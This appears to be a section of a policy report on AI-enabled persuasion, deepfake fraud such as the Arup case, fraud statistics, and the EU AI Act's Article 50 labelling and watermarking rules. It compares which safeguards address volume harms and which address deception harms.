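Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a company that wanted large effects would have to persuade people openly, which is easier to notice and regulate. Their experiment is the best evidence so far on how laboratory and field results differ, but it covers one subject and one kind of campaign. A company with hundreds of millions of users could steer answers on many subjects at once, and a shift of one point can decide a close vote. The experiment also tested only what a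 chatbot's owner could do, whereas an outsider would first have to get people to use a chatbot.

A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. If a campaign gets 2 percent of voters to hold one conversation with a chatbot and wins over 10 percent of them, its support rises by 0.2 percentage points. To gain two points at that rate, it would have to reach a fifth of the electorate.

### The argument that fears are overblown

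In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that scarce attention would limit the harm from AI-made falsehoods. They considered fears that AI might make misinformation more plentiful, convincing or personal. On quantity, they replied that false stories were already free and abundant, yet the average internet user saw few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, read most of them and could already find as many as they wanted.

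Sceptics thought that better-quality misinformation would matter little because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. By one estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance towards misinformation. Personalised messages had shown small effects, and AI did not remove the cost of reaching people.

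After the elections of 2024, Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the predicted effects had not appeared. They added evidence that campaigns achieve little even with very large budgets. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion. A review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal results.

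Those experiments tested advertisements and brief contact, which differ from a conversation that supplies 20 facts. The results in *Science* and *Nature* therefore weaken the general claim that persuasion is hard. They support the claim about personalisation, which added less than half a point. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues strongly supports the claim about reach. Disagreement about the danger is now mostly over whether AI can draw people into long conversations they did not ask for.

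### Personal chatbots and coordinated personas

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was mandated by governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The report found good laboratory evidence that AI changes beliefs, but little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective in the real world. It gives some of the same reasons as Simon and Altay, including the cost of distribution and the competing views that people meet outside a laboratory.

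They are less confident that this will last. People who use AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its output persuasive. Tens of millions of people already use companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner. Whoever controls such a chatbot already has a way to reach the people who talk to it every evening.

The field experiment partly tests this idea. Participants' trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks, but weeks of further use did little to persuade them. However, a work assistant that people are paid to use is a poor substitute for a companion chatbot, and nobody has run the same experiment with a companion.

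Coordinated AI personas would not depend on people choosing to open a chatbot. In a 2026 article in *Science* on "AI swarms", Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned that one operator could run many AI accounts, each with its own identity and memory, that join online groups and adjust their arguments to the replies. This would be astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, so even accurate arguments could do harm.

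Such accounts could join discussions where people are already talking about politics, whereas the chatbot in the field experiment had to wait for a chance to bring it up. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier called the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then misinform them entirely speculative. It is less speculative now, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. There is still no evidence that these conversations change many minds, and a persona must compete for attention with everyone else in the group.

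### Elections from 2024 to 2026

The best-known AI deception of the 2024 American campaign was a phone call that used an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters not to vote, two days before the state's January primary. Biden was not on the ballot but won easily with write-in votes, and nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

Few other deceptions that year drew as much attention. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* concluded that generative AI had not changed the information landscape as much as commentators had expected. It still warned about fakes released at the last minute, which leave little time for a correction. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that it had been "remarkably hard to fool huge swathes of voters with deepfakes", according to The Daily Beast's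 *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet*.

Counts of AI-made falsehoods are consistent with these judgments. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that AI had produced only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media. They also report that AI companies' own investigations of influence operations found little evidence that people shared the material widely. The 1 percent figure may be too low, since people often fail to recognise AI text, and the companies have a reason to find that misuse of their products did little damage.

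The 2024 elections support Simon and Altay's view that generative AI would not have the large effects some people had predicted. They do not rule out small effects, because a one-point shift could not be distinguished from the effects of the economy, the candidates and the weather. Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with strong news media, so it may not apply where voters have fewer reliable sources.

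Later elections have not changed this conclusion much. The experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found effects of about ten points, but only among volunteers who talked to the researchers' chatbots. They did not measure how many other voters had such conversations, or with whom. In Armenia in June 2026, pro-Russian sites published more but mainstream outlets cited Russian material less, which again suggests that reach is the limit.

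The US midterms of November 2026 are too recent for a fair test, because researchers usually need months to link what people saw with records of who voted. The nearest evidence comes from the field experiment with voters in three states, whose final survey closed on 1 October, about a month before the vote. Participants were less likely to mention abortion, immigration or the war in Iran to the chatbot than jobs and the economy. A chatbot covertly trying to persuade them would therefore have had even fewer opportunities on those subjects than it had on basic income.

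### When people dismiss true material as fake

Deepfakes can also do harm by making people doubt what is real. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a large crowd at an airport in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures. People online argued that the crowd should have been reflected in the side of Harris's plane, but the Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane stood at an angle to the crowd.

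This is also deception harm, because people came to believe that a real event had not happened. The accuser does not need AI, and relies instead on the public's knowledge that convincing fakes exist. Legal scholars call the advantage this gives dishonest people the "liar's dividend".

There is some experimental evidence that politicians can gain support by calling true reports false. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed in some cases by an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. The denial raised support for the politician when the report was in writing but did little when there was a video. They collected their data before AI video was good enough to fool most people, so video may now be less effective against false denials.

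Simon, Altay and Mercier think that the technology matters less than the politician's supporters. Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a real recording of him boasting about groping women, in 2017, when few people could have faked it. They are right that the tactic is old, but calling a recording fake then meant alleging an elaborate forgery. Now that anyone with a phone could make a fake, the claim is more plausible to undecided people.

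Doubting true news may be a larger risk for most readers than believing false news. Simon and Altay cite a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. General warnings could make this scepticism worse. The Daily Beast's article mentions a 2023 *New York Times* report that AI-made images were uncommon early in the war in Gaza, but that the belief that they were everywhere had damaged trust in the reporting.

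The German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tested the effect of such a warning by showing a randomly chosen group of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. The economists Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues (2025) found that these readers became more concerned about misinformation and that their trust in news fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. They also trusted the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* less.

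Yet their daily visits to the newspaper's site rose by 2.5 percent over the next few days, and after five months they were about a third less likely to have cancelled a subscription. The economists suggest that a reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common, even to people who trust it a little less than before. But all these readers already had a newspaper to turn to. People without one might react to the same warning by believing nothing, or by relying more on friends and favourite politicians, and the experiment could not show which.

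## Deepfake fraud: the Arup transfer and impersonation since

In January 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm with more than 18,000 staff, sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after an urgent order that appeared to come from a senior manager. An employee in that position may feel unable to wait or to ask anyone else, whereas a newspaper reader who doubts a photograph can wait to see whether other outlets confirm it.

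### How the Arup fraud worked

In mid-January the worker received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but he put his doubts aside after joining a video call with what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone he saw on the call was fake, according to a police officer quoted in Gangcuangco's *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*. Over about a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post. The money was gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January. A week later, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the police had arrested nobody.

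Arup said that none of its internal systems had been compromised, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. The fraudsters needed only one person who could make payments. The order seemed to come from a senior officer, so refusing it would have felt like disobedience, and the secrecy gave the worker a reason not to ask a colleague about it. The payment process let him rely on a face and a voice as proof that the order was genuine, so the fraudsters could supply both the order and the proof.

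By both tests, the Arup fraud is an extreme case of harm from deception rather than volume. One person's false belief led to all 15 payments, which averaged about $1.7 million each.

Criminals had used the same trick with sound alone five years earlier. Nixon Peabody (2019), an American law firm, summarised a case in which the head of a British energy company sent $243,000, about a hundredth of what Arup lost, after a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its parent company. He recognised the caller's "slight German accent". He grew suspicious when two more requests followed, and did not pay them.

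### Larger frauds since 2024

On 5 November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people accused of taking about $129 million from companies by impersonating executives and lawyers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested them in Spain and Britain between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. No court has convicted them on these charges, and one defendant's lawyers deny the allegations, according to Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026). Heaton lists individual losses from about $4.6 million at a Massachusetts mutual fund company to about $11.5 million at a British technology company.

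ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method. An accounting employee received an email about a confidential deal, apparently from the chief executive, followed by a call in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The "executive" then passed the employee to a "lawyer", who explained where to send the money. The "lawyer" seemed to confirm the request but, as at Arup, the confirmation came from the same group that made it.

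Senior people can also fall for this kind of fraud. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* that an Italian bank lost nearly €100 million in a messaging scam that used AI, and that its chairman had believed he was talking to a lawyer.

A video call can also fail to verify someone's identity when the company itself requests the call. The US Department of Justice alleges that staff at a telecommunications company's American subsidiary hid an employee's departure for almost five years and collected his salary. When human resources wanted an exit interview, the staff allegedly recruited an impostor. Human resources then asked for a video call, and the impostor used an AI program to appear with the former employee's face.

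### What official figures can count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of them mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Frauds like Arup's are classed as business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to divert a payment. Despite the name, the category includes fraud by phone and video call.

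| Type of crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | 2025 losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Romance and family scams | $653 million | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | $7 million (0.9%) |
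| All types | $12.5 billion | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

The last column is a poor measure of how much money fraudsters stole using AI, because it depends on what victims wrote. Victims may not mention AI if a perfect voice clone fooled them, and may wrongly blame it for a human impersonation. Losses from a bogus "AI trading" scheme could also count even if the fraudsters used no AI. The FBI attributes the gap between AI-linked and total investment losses to victims who do not realise that AI was involved. That is probably part of the explanation, but the gap would also be large if most of these frauds did not use AI.

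The FBI's figure for AI-linked business email compromise looks too low. It covers only 135 complaints. If a third of the alleged $129 million was stolen in 2025, that one group took about $43 million that year, more than the FBI's total. However, some of the victims were outside the United States and may not have complained to the FBI.

The FBI did not record mentions of AI in earlier years, so the trend is unknown. Total losses are a rough substitute, since they do not depend on whether victims noticed AI. Losses from business email compromise rose only 3 percent between 2023 and 2025. If deepfakes of executives had greatly increased this type of fraud, losses should have grown faster, unless companies' defences also improved. Losses from investment fraud grew by 89 percent, but $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses involved cryptocurrency, which attracts criminals for reasons other than AI.

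Other official counts also include all impostor fraud, whether or not AI played a part. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion in 2024. Over a million of the 2025 reports concerned impostors, who took more than $3.5 billion, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress.

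### Cloned voices in calls to families

In a "distress" call, a parent or grandparent hears what sounds like a relative who has been arrested or injured and needs money at once. Fear and urgency make it feel wrong to stop and check, as a chief executive's authority does. The FBI reports that people lost over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, about a fifth of what Arup lost in a week.

The true figure could be much higher, since some victims are too embarrassed to report the scam. But AI's share is unclear. Callers ran this scam before voice cloning existed, relying on sobs and a poor connection, and a victim without a recording cannot tell whether the voice was cloned. The FBI has also warned of criminals who alter photographs to make fake kidnappings look real.

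### Cheap messages and more victims

Arup's loss came from one attempt, but most fraud relies on many. Suppose a message tailored to one person takes a fraudster $5 worth of time to write, and one recipient in 1,000 sends $2,000. Each message brings in $2 on average, so the fraudster would lose $3 on each one. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, each message makes a profit of $1.90, even though it is no more convincing than before. If the fraudster sent 100,000 of them, 100 people would lose a total of $200,000. At 10 cents a message, the fraudster would break even if only one recipient in 20,000 paid.

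The alleged $129 million scheme also relied on volume, since prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies. If the average victim lost $5 million, there were about 26 victims. If the group targeted 2,000 companies, about one attempt in 77 succeeded, and the success rate would be lower if it targeted more. Careful impersonation can therefore be very profitable even when it fails almost every time.

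The harm in these cases comes from deception, and sending more messages increases it. A recipient who recognises the fake loses a few seconds, and honest labels on all 100,000 messages would prevent nearly every loss.

A controlled test in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) supports the idea that AI lowers the cost of sending phishing emails without necessarily outperforming a skilled human. The emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up information, used publicly available facts about their recipients.

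| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

AI alone matched the experts, so it would let a skilled fraudster produce more messages of about the same quality. An unskilled fraudster would gain more, because each message would also be more effective, with the click rate rising from 12 to 54 percent. About 40 percent of people in the AI groups said personalisation made them trust the email more, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group. But clicking is an early step, and far fewer people go on to send money.

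*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found a similar result using ratings instead of clicks. Participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media posts as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing samples. Both groups of participants had moderate knowledge of phishing. The comparison may overstate AI's advantage, because a collection of known phishing emails probably leaves out the ones nobody noticed.

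Conversation is the larger expense in investment fraud, where criminals may spend weeks winning a victim's trust. The FBI reports that many of these operations are in Southeast Asia and use trafficked people as forced labour, and that scammers use AI to quickly produce thousands of differently worded conversations. Neither experiment tested a long conversation of this kind.

Fraudsters sometimes use a flood of messages to cover a deception. Clark Hill, an American law firm, describes callers who posed as another firm's bank. While the firm's business manager was on the phone, hundreds of emails arrived, apparently to hide what was happening to the account. Within minutes the fraudsters attempted 28 transfers worth about $2.2 million. The bank stopped 16 and flagged the rest, which it is believed to have frozen. The emails were meant to use up the manager's attention, so they did not have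 to convince anyone.

### Why a second route works against a perfect fake

The simplest defence is to end the call and contact the supposed caller on a number the company already had. If the request is false, the real executive will say so. This works however convincing the fake is, because the fraudster controls only the call he started.

Suppose that a fake has a chance q of convincing the employee, and the fraudster has a chance r of also controlling the second route. If the employee always checks through that route, the payment goes through with probability q × r. If r is one in 1,000, even a perfect fake (q = 1) succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. Without the check, a poor fake that convinces 5 percent of employees succeeds 50 times as often.

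The fraudster can beat this defence by supplying the second route himself. According to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, the false lawyers in the New York case used the names of real lawyers at large firms, so a web search would have seemed to confirm them. Calling the law firm's published number would probably have exposed the fraud, but calling the number in the email would not. Criminals can also take over someone's phone number by deceiving the phone company, but the FBI received only 971 complaints of this in 2025, compared with 24,768 of business email compromise.

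The check also fails if employees use it only when they are suspicious, since a good fake does not make them suspicious. If they skip it half the time, a perfect fake succeeds about half the time. A company must therefore require it for every large payment to a new account, including urgent requests from the chief executive. The work of checking grows with the number of such payments, and a flood of fake requests adds little to it as long as staff ignore the obvious ones.

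### Other defences

Requiring a second person to approve a payment helps if that person checks something independently. Alleged fraudsters seeking about $2.85 million deceived an employee at a New York investment bank into authorising a transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it. The indictment does not include why the back office stopped the transfer, so the case does not show which check worked. A month later, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the same scheme.

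If two people each have a 10 percent chance of believing a fake and judge it independently, there is a 1 percent chance that both believe it. If the second person relies on the first one's account of the call, that chance stays close to 10 percent. If both join the same video call, they could be equally deceived.

Delaying a payment gives someone time to notice the fraud. Arup's transfers took about a week, so a hold of several days on payments to new accounts might have saved much of the money if anyone had questioned the first transfer. When victims report quickly, banks can often stop payments that have already left. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze 58 percent of the money. The FBI had something to act on in these cases, so the rate for fraud in general is much lower. Holds also inconvenience honest customers and do little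 for a victim who still believes the story when the hold ends.

Caller verification checks that a call comes from the number on the screen, which can stop someone from faking a bank's number. But it doesn't confirm who is speaking, and it would not have helped on the Arup video call.

Deepfake detectors can raise far more false alarms than real ones when fakes are rare. If a company holds 100,000 video calls a year and one is fake, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of real calls would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Detectors may also fall behind new generators, as those for AI text have. Some of the deception doesn't involve deepfakes at all. One of the New York defendants allegedly played the lawyers in his own voice, with the help of a handwritten script. Fraudsters also will not label their fakes, even if the law requires it.

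Calling back works only if the fraudster is impersonating a real person. The sweetheart in a romance scam and the adviser in an investment scam are often invented, so there is no genuine person to call. These victims need to hear from someone outside the deception, such as a relative, a bank or the police. Through a programme called Operation Level Up, the FBI finds and contacts people who are being cheated in cryptocurrency investment scams. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, and 78 percent of them had not known they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them about $226 million.

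## Labels on AI-made content: Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The FBI warns investment fraud victims after the fraud has begun. The European Union has tried to inform people earlier. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that build generative AI to mark its output and many of those who publish the output to disclose that AI produced it.

### Who has to label what

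The act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and offer it on the European market, from deployers, which use one in their work. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that publishes ChatGPT's summaries is a deployer. Both can have duties even if they are based outside the EU. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the amended text of the law, which includes four duties that concern AI-made content.

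| Who must act | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing help, or small changes to a user's own material |
| Deployers who make deepfakes | Disclose that AI made or altered them | Art, satire and fiction need only a discreet notice |
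| Deployers who publish AI text to inform people about matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote or altered it | Text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

In July the European Commission (2026) published non-binding guidelines on these duties. They define deepfakes broadly. An image can count even if its subject does not exist, as long as it plausibly could, and even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. For example, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff is a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software, so a hidden mark is not enough.

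The rule on text is much narrower. It covers subjects such as politics, health and science, and it does not apply if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text, not just the spelling. A website that posts unreviewed AI articles on EU policy needs a label, as would a site like DCWeekly aimed at European readers, unless its operators properly checked each article. A newspaper does not need to label an AI-written summary that its editor has checked, so readers cannot conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the text.

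Private individuals are mostly exempt from labeling deepfakes. In June, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reported that the draft guidelines might cover individuals who spread deepfakes about matters of public interest. The final guidelines exclude deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and post on social media, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. A hobbyist can post a fake video of a politician giving an invented speech without a visible label, although the provider of the tool must still mark the video.

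Online platforms that only carry other people's material are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and help users detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require them to. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also require visible labels and hidden marks but, unlike Article 50, require platforms to check uploaded files for the marks and add a notice when they find one. If a file has no mark but the platform detects signs of AI, it must tell users that it suspects AI made the content.

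### The dates and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. It did not change the substance of the labelling duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

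Deployers had no extension. They do not have to label deepfakes made before 2 August, but they must label covered text published after that date, even if AI wrote it earlier. National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower figure.

The law does not specify a marking technology, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice with the details, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged adequate. Companies that sign can show that they comply by following the code, and others have to prove compliance another way. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed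 both.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) states that no single kind of mark is currently good enough. It generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio and video.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored alongside the content of a file, such as the time a camera took a photograph. An image generator can add a statement to the metadata that AI made the image. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image or the statement, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, points out that C2PA is the only existing standard that meets the code's description, although the code does not name it.

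A forger cannot change the statement without breaking the signature, but can easily delete both. A screenshot loses them because it is a new file, and many websites strip metadata from uploaded pictures. The new copy looks the same as a file that never had a label.

Companies that sign the code must forbid users from deliberately removing the metadata. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. The code encourages signatories that run online platforms to preserve the metadata but does not require it.

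### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that people do not notice but software can detect. An image generator might make thousands of pixels slightly lighter or darker according to a secret pattern. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the pattern usually survives. Heavy cropping, heavy blurring, or redrawing the picture with another AI model can destroy it.

Text pasted from a chatbot has no place for metadata, so the code requires only a watermark. In one common method, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two equal groups at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Human writing should use words from the favoured group about half the time, while watermarked text might use them 70 percent of the time.

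| Text | Words from the favoured group | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 14 | about 6 percent |
| 200 words | 140 | less than one in ten million |
| 200 words, half of them rewritten | 120 | about 0.3 percent |

In the last row, the 100 words that still follow the pattern contribute 70 favoured words and the 100 rewritten words contribute 50 by chance, for a total of 120. A detector with a threshold of 120 would wrongly flag nearly 60 of 20,000 letters written by people. A stricter detector would miss the rewritten text.

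The code allows for this weakness. It exempts very short text and requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Companies must offer free tools for detecting their marks, but they may restrict the tools for plain text to verified experts, because a wrong result could mislead the public. The code lists journalists, researchers, regulators and fact-checkers as examples. It does not mention recruiters or software maintainers, who receive much of the unwanted text.

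People checking content also have to try each company's tool, since a detector finds only the marks it was built for. The code requires signatories to introduce a shared way of directing these checks to the right tool by 2 February 2027. According to Massin (2026) in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Google already works with partners including OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia on transparency across platforms, which includes the SynthID watermark.

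These measures do not help when a system adds no mark. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to switch off the watermarking. Separate software can guess whether unmarked text came from AI, but it makes errors, and the code's drafters did not consider such detection mature enough to satisfy the law.

### What labels do to readers

Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labelling messages as AI-made did not make them less persuasive. This fits the chatbot experiments, in which people changed their views even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

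Labels can affect what people think of a text without changing their view of its subject. In the experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label made readers rate a text about a policy as less accurate and take less interest in the policy. The label had no statistically significant effect on their support for the policy, whether the text argued for one side or presented both.

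Perceived accuracy fell less when the researchers had first drawn participants' attention to the use of AI in writing. The study took place when few people knew much about generative AI, so the effect may shrink as people become familiar with AI text. A visible label may then do less to make readers cautious.

Some of the distrust may come from people wrongly assuming that a machine did everything. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media feeds, describes work by Altay and Gilardi that linked this assumption to scepticism about AI-labelled headlines. The code's icons might reduce the problem, since they can show whether AI created an item or only altered it. But publishers can still lose some trust by being open about their use of AI. In another study that the paper describes, by Li and Lu, people trusted news organisations less when the organisations used generated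 images in place of photographs. Explaining that the images protected someone's privacy reduced the loss of trust but did not eliminate it.

Labels can also change belief in unlabelled content. The same paper reports an experiment in which labelling AI-made images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated, as intended. But it also made participants more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less willing to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

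Whether such labels reduce false belief overall depends on what share of false claims carry one. Suppose people believe 40 percent of the false claims they see, and labels lower this to 30 percent for labelled claims but raise it to 42 percent for the rest. If 10 of 100 false claims have labels, people believe 3 of those and 37.8 of the other 90, or 40.8 in all, slightly more than the 40 they would believe without labels. In this example, labels reduce false belief only if more than a sixth of false claims carry them.

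The real share could be far lower than a sixth. In the count that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI produced only about 1 percent of the misleading content, and some of that would lose its marks or never have any. The side effect is probably weaker when labels are rare, because people who seldom see labels are less likely to notice when one is missing. Article 50 may not backfire, but the arithmetic is a reason to measure how labels affect unlabelled items.

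### AI-made, false or too many

People may want a label to show whether AI made an item, whether the item is false, or whether there are already too many like it. Article 50 deals only with AI's part in making it. Knowing that AI generated a flood warning doesn't tell people whether the warning is accurate, and articles written by humans can also be false. A real photograph may get an AI mark if its owner uses an AI tool to change the background, and a politician could then cite the mark to deny that the photograph is real.

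A label warning of falsehood would help more against deception than one that only identifies content as AI-made. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research by Wittenberg and colleagues comparing labels about how content was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. But labels that only identified AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and warnings about harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

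Warning people that a claim is misleading takes much more work than labeling content as AI-made. A generator can label its output automatically, because the label records only that the item is AI-made. Before anyone can warn that a claim is misleading, someone has to investigate it, and a flood of claims would soon exceed fact-checkers' capacity.

Fraudsters like those who deceived Arup will not apply a visible label. The provider's hidden mark is more likely to expose them because it does not depend on the user's honesty. A careful fraudster would choose a tool that adds no mark, but one who used a commercial video generator might produce a watermark without knowing it, and meeting software that detected it could warn the other people on the call. The code encourages providers to help build detectors into communication platforms but does not require it.

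Labels can do more about volume if software acts on them. Visible labels would not shorten a recruiter's pile of applications, but a machine-readable mark lets a search engine or a streaming service sort items before anyone sees them. Deezer already filters its recommendations this way, although it uses its own detector instead of marks from the generators. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, dates Meta's approach to identifying and labelling AI content on its platforms to February 2024.

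Suppose a service receives 1,000 items a day, half of them AI-made, and 60 percent of the AI-made items still carry a working mark. A user who filters out the marked items has 30 percent fewer to look through, but 200 of the remaining 700 are AI-made. Once filtering becomes common, people who keep their marks lose their audience to people who remove them, so the share of AI-made items with working marks may fall.

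Article 50 also leaves out much of the material that overloads institutions. A cover letter or a private vulnerability report is not published to inform the public, so its sender has no duty to disclose AI use. The Commission's guidance exempts source code from the requirement for machine-readable marks, so AI-written pull requests need none. Even a perfect mark would do little to help curl filter out bad reports, because accurate reports now involve AI as well.

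## Which safeguards fit which harm

Article 50 requires companies to disclose that AI made an item. Whether the disclosure protects anyone depends on how the item causes harm. Cases differ in how much time or money it takes to send an item and to handle it, whether the receiver may ignore it, and whether one person believing it is enough to cause the loss.

### How the cases differ

Sending became cheap in almost all of these cases. Weiss's thousand machine-written comments cost less than $100, and a scan that listed 3,560 possible flaws in a business application cost $315. Low sending costs matter most where each item earns little, because more items become worth sending. They matter less in a fraud like the one at Arup, where the organisers could have spent $1 million on preparation and still made more than $24 million.

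Handling time varies widely. The curl team takes between one and a half and twelve hours to handle a report, while an official can read an email in about a minute. A Deezer listener spends no time on a track that never reaches a playlist.

The curl maintainers cannot ignore a report that may describe a real vulnerability, and a US agency must consider every relevant comment. People using search engines or music services can ignore nearly everything, because a company's software sorts the items before anyone sees them. A flood then burdens the software, and it harms people only when the software makes mistakes. Arup's finance worker could in principle have refused the order, but an urgent instruction from a senior officer probably felt mandatory.

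The deception at Arup had to fool only one person, as does a fake distress call to a grandparent. A false story about a candidate has to convince many people before it changes an election. The vote in Southern California falls between these cases, because the result would have changed if two board members had switched sides.

In the floods at curl, arXiv and the journals, items are quick to send but slow to handle, and the receiver has to look at each one. The queue can grow without anyone believing anything false. In the mixed cases, volume helped a deception work. The firms behind the net neutrality comments needed millions of letters to fake a count of supporters. Michael Smith needed hundreds of thousands of songs to hide his bots, and DCWeekly's operators needed ordinary articles to make the site look like a newsroom. A limit on volume would have hindered all of these schemes, even though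 the main harm came from a false belief.

### Misdirected safeguards

A safeguard is misdirected when it acts on something the harm does not depend on. One way to check is to imagine the safeguard working perfectly and ask whether the harm would remain. An accurate AI label on every cover letter would still leave a recruiter with six hundred letters to read. Arup's attackers would still have taken the money if a perfect cap had limited them to one video call.

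A well-aimed safeguard can also fail because people get around it. curl's ban on people who sent slop targeted those causing the extra work, but they could open new accounts for free. Better enforcement can fix that kind of failure, but it cannot fix a safeguard aimed at the wrong target.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Effect on volume harm | Effect on deception harm | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
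| Rate limit | Items per sender | Reduces it until senders multiply | Little if one item is enough | Honest people with many items |
| Fee or deposit | Sending cost | Reduces worthless items | Little where each success pays well | Senders with little money |
| Proof of one account per person | Accounts per person | Makes limits and bans harder to evade | Hinders invented crowds | People who need anonymity |
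| Check of a named person's identity or consent | Who is speaking | Little | Strong against borrowed names | Senders and staff |
| Refusal by an AI model | Content of a request | Almost none | Stops openly harmful requests | Users with innocent requests |
| Account ban by an AI company | A user's pattern of requests | Some, if few accounts produce the flood | Interrupts an operation | Investigators and wrongly banned users |
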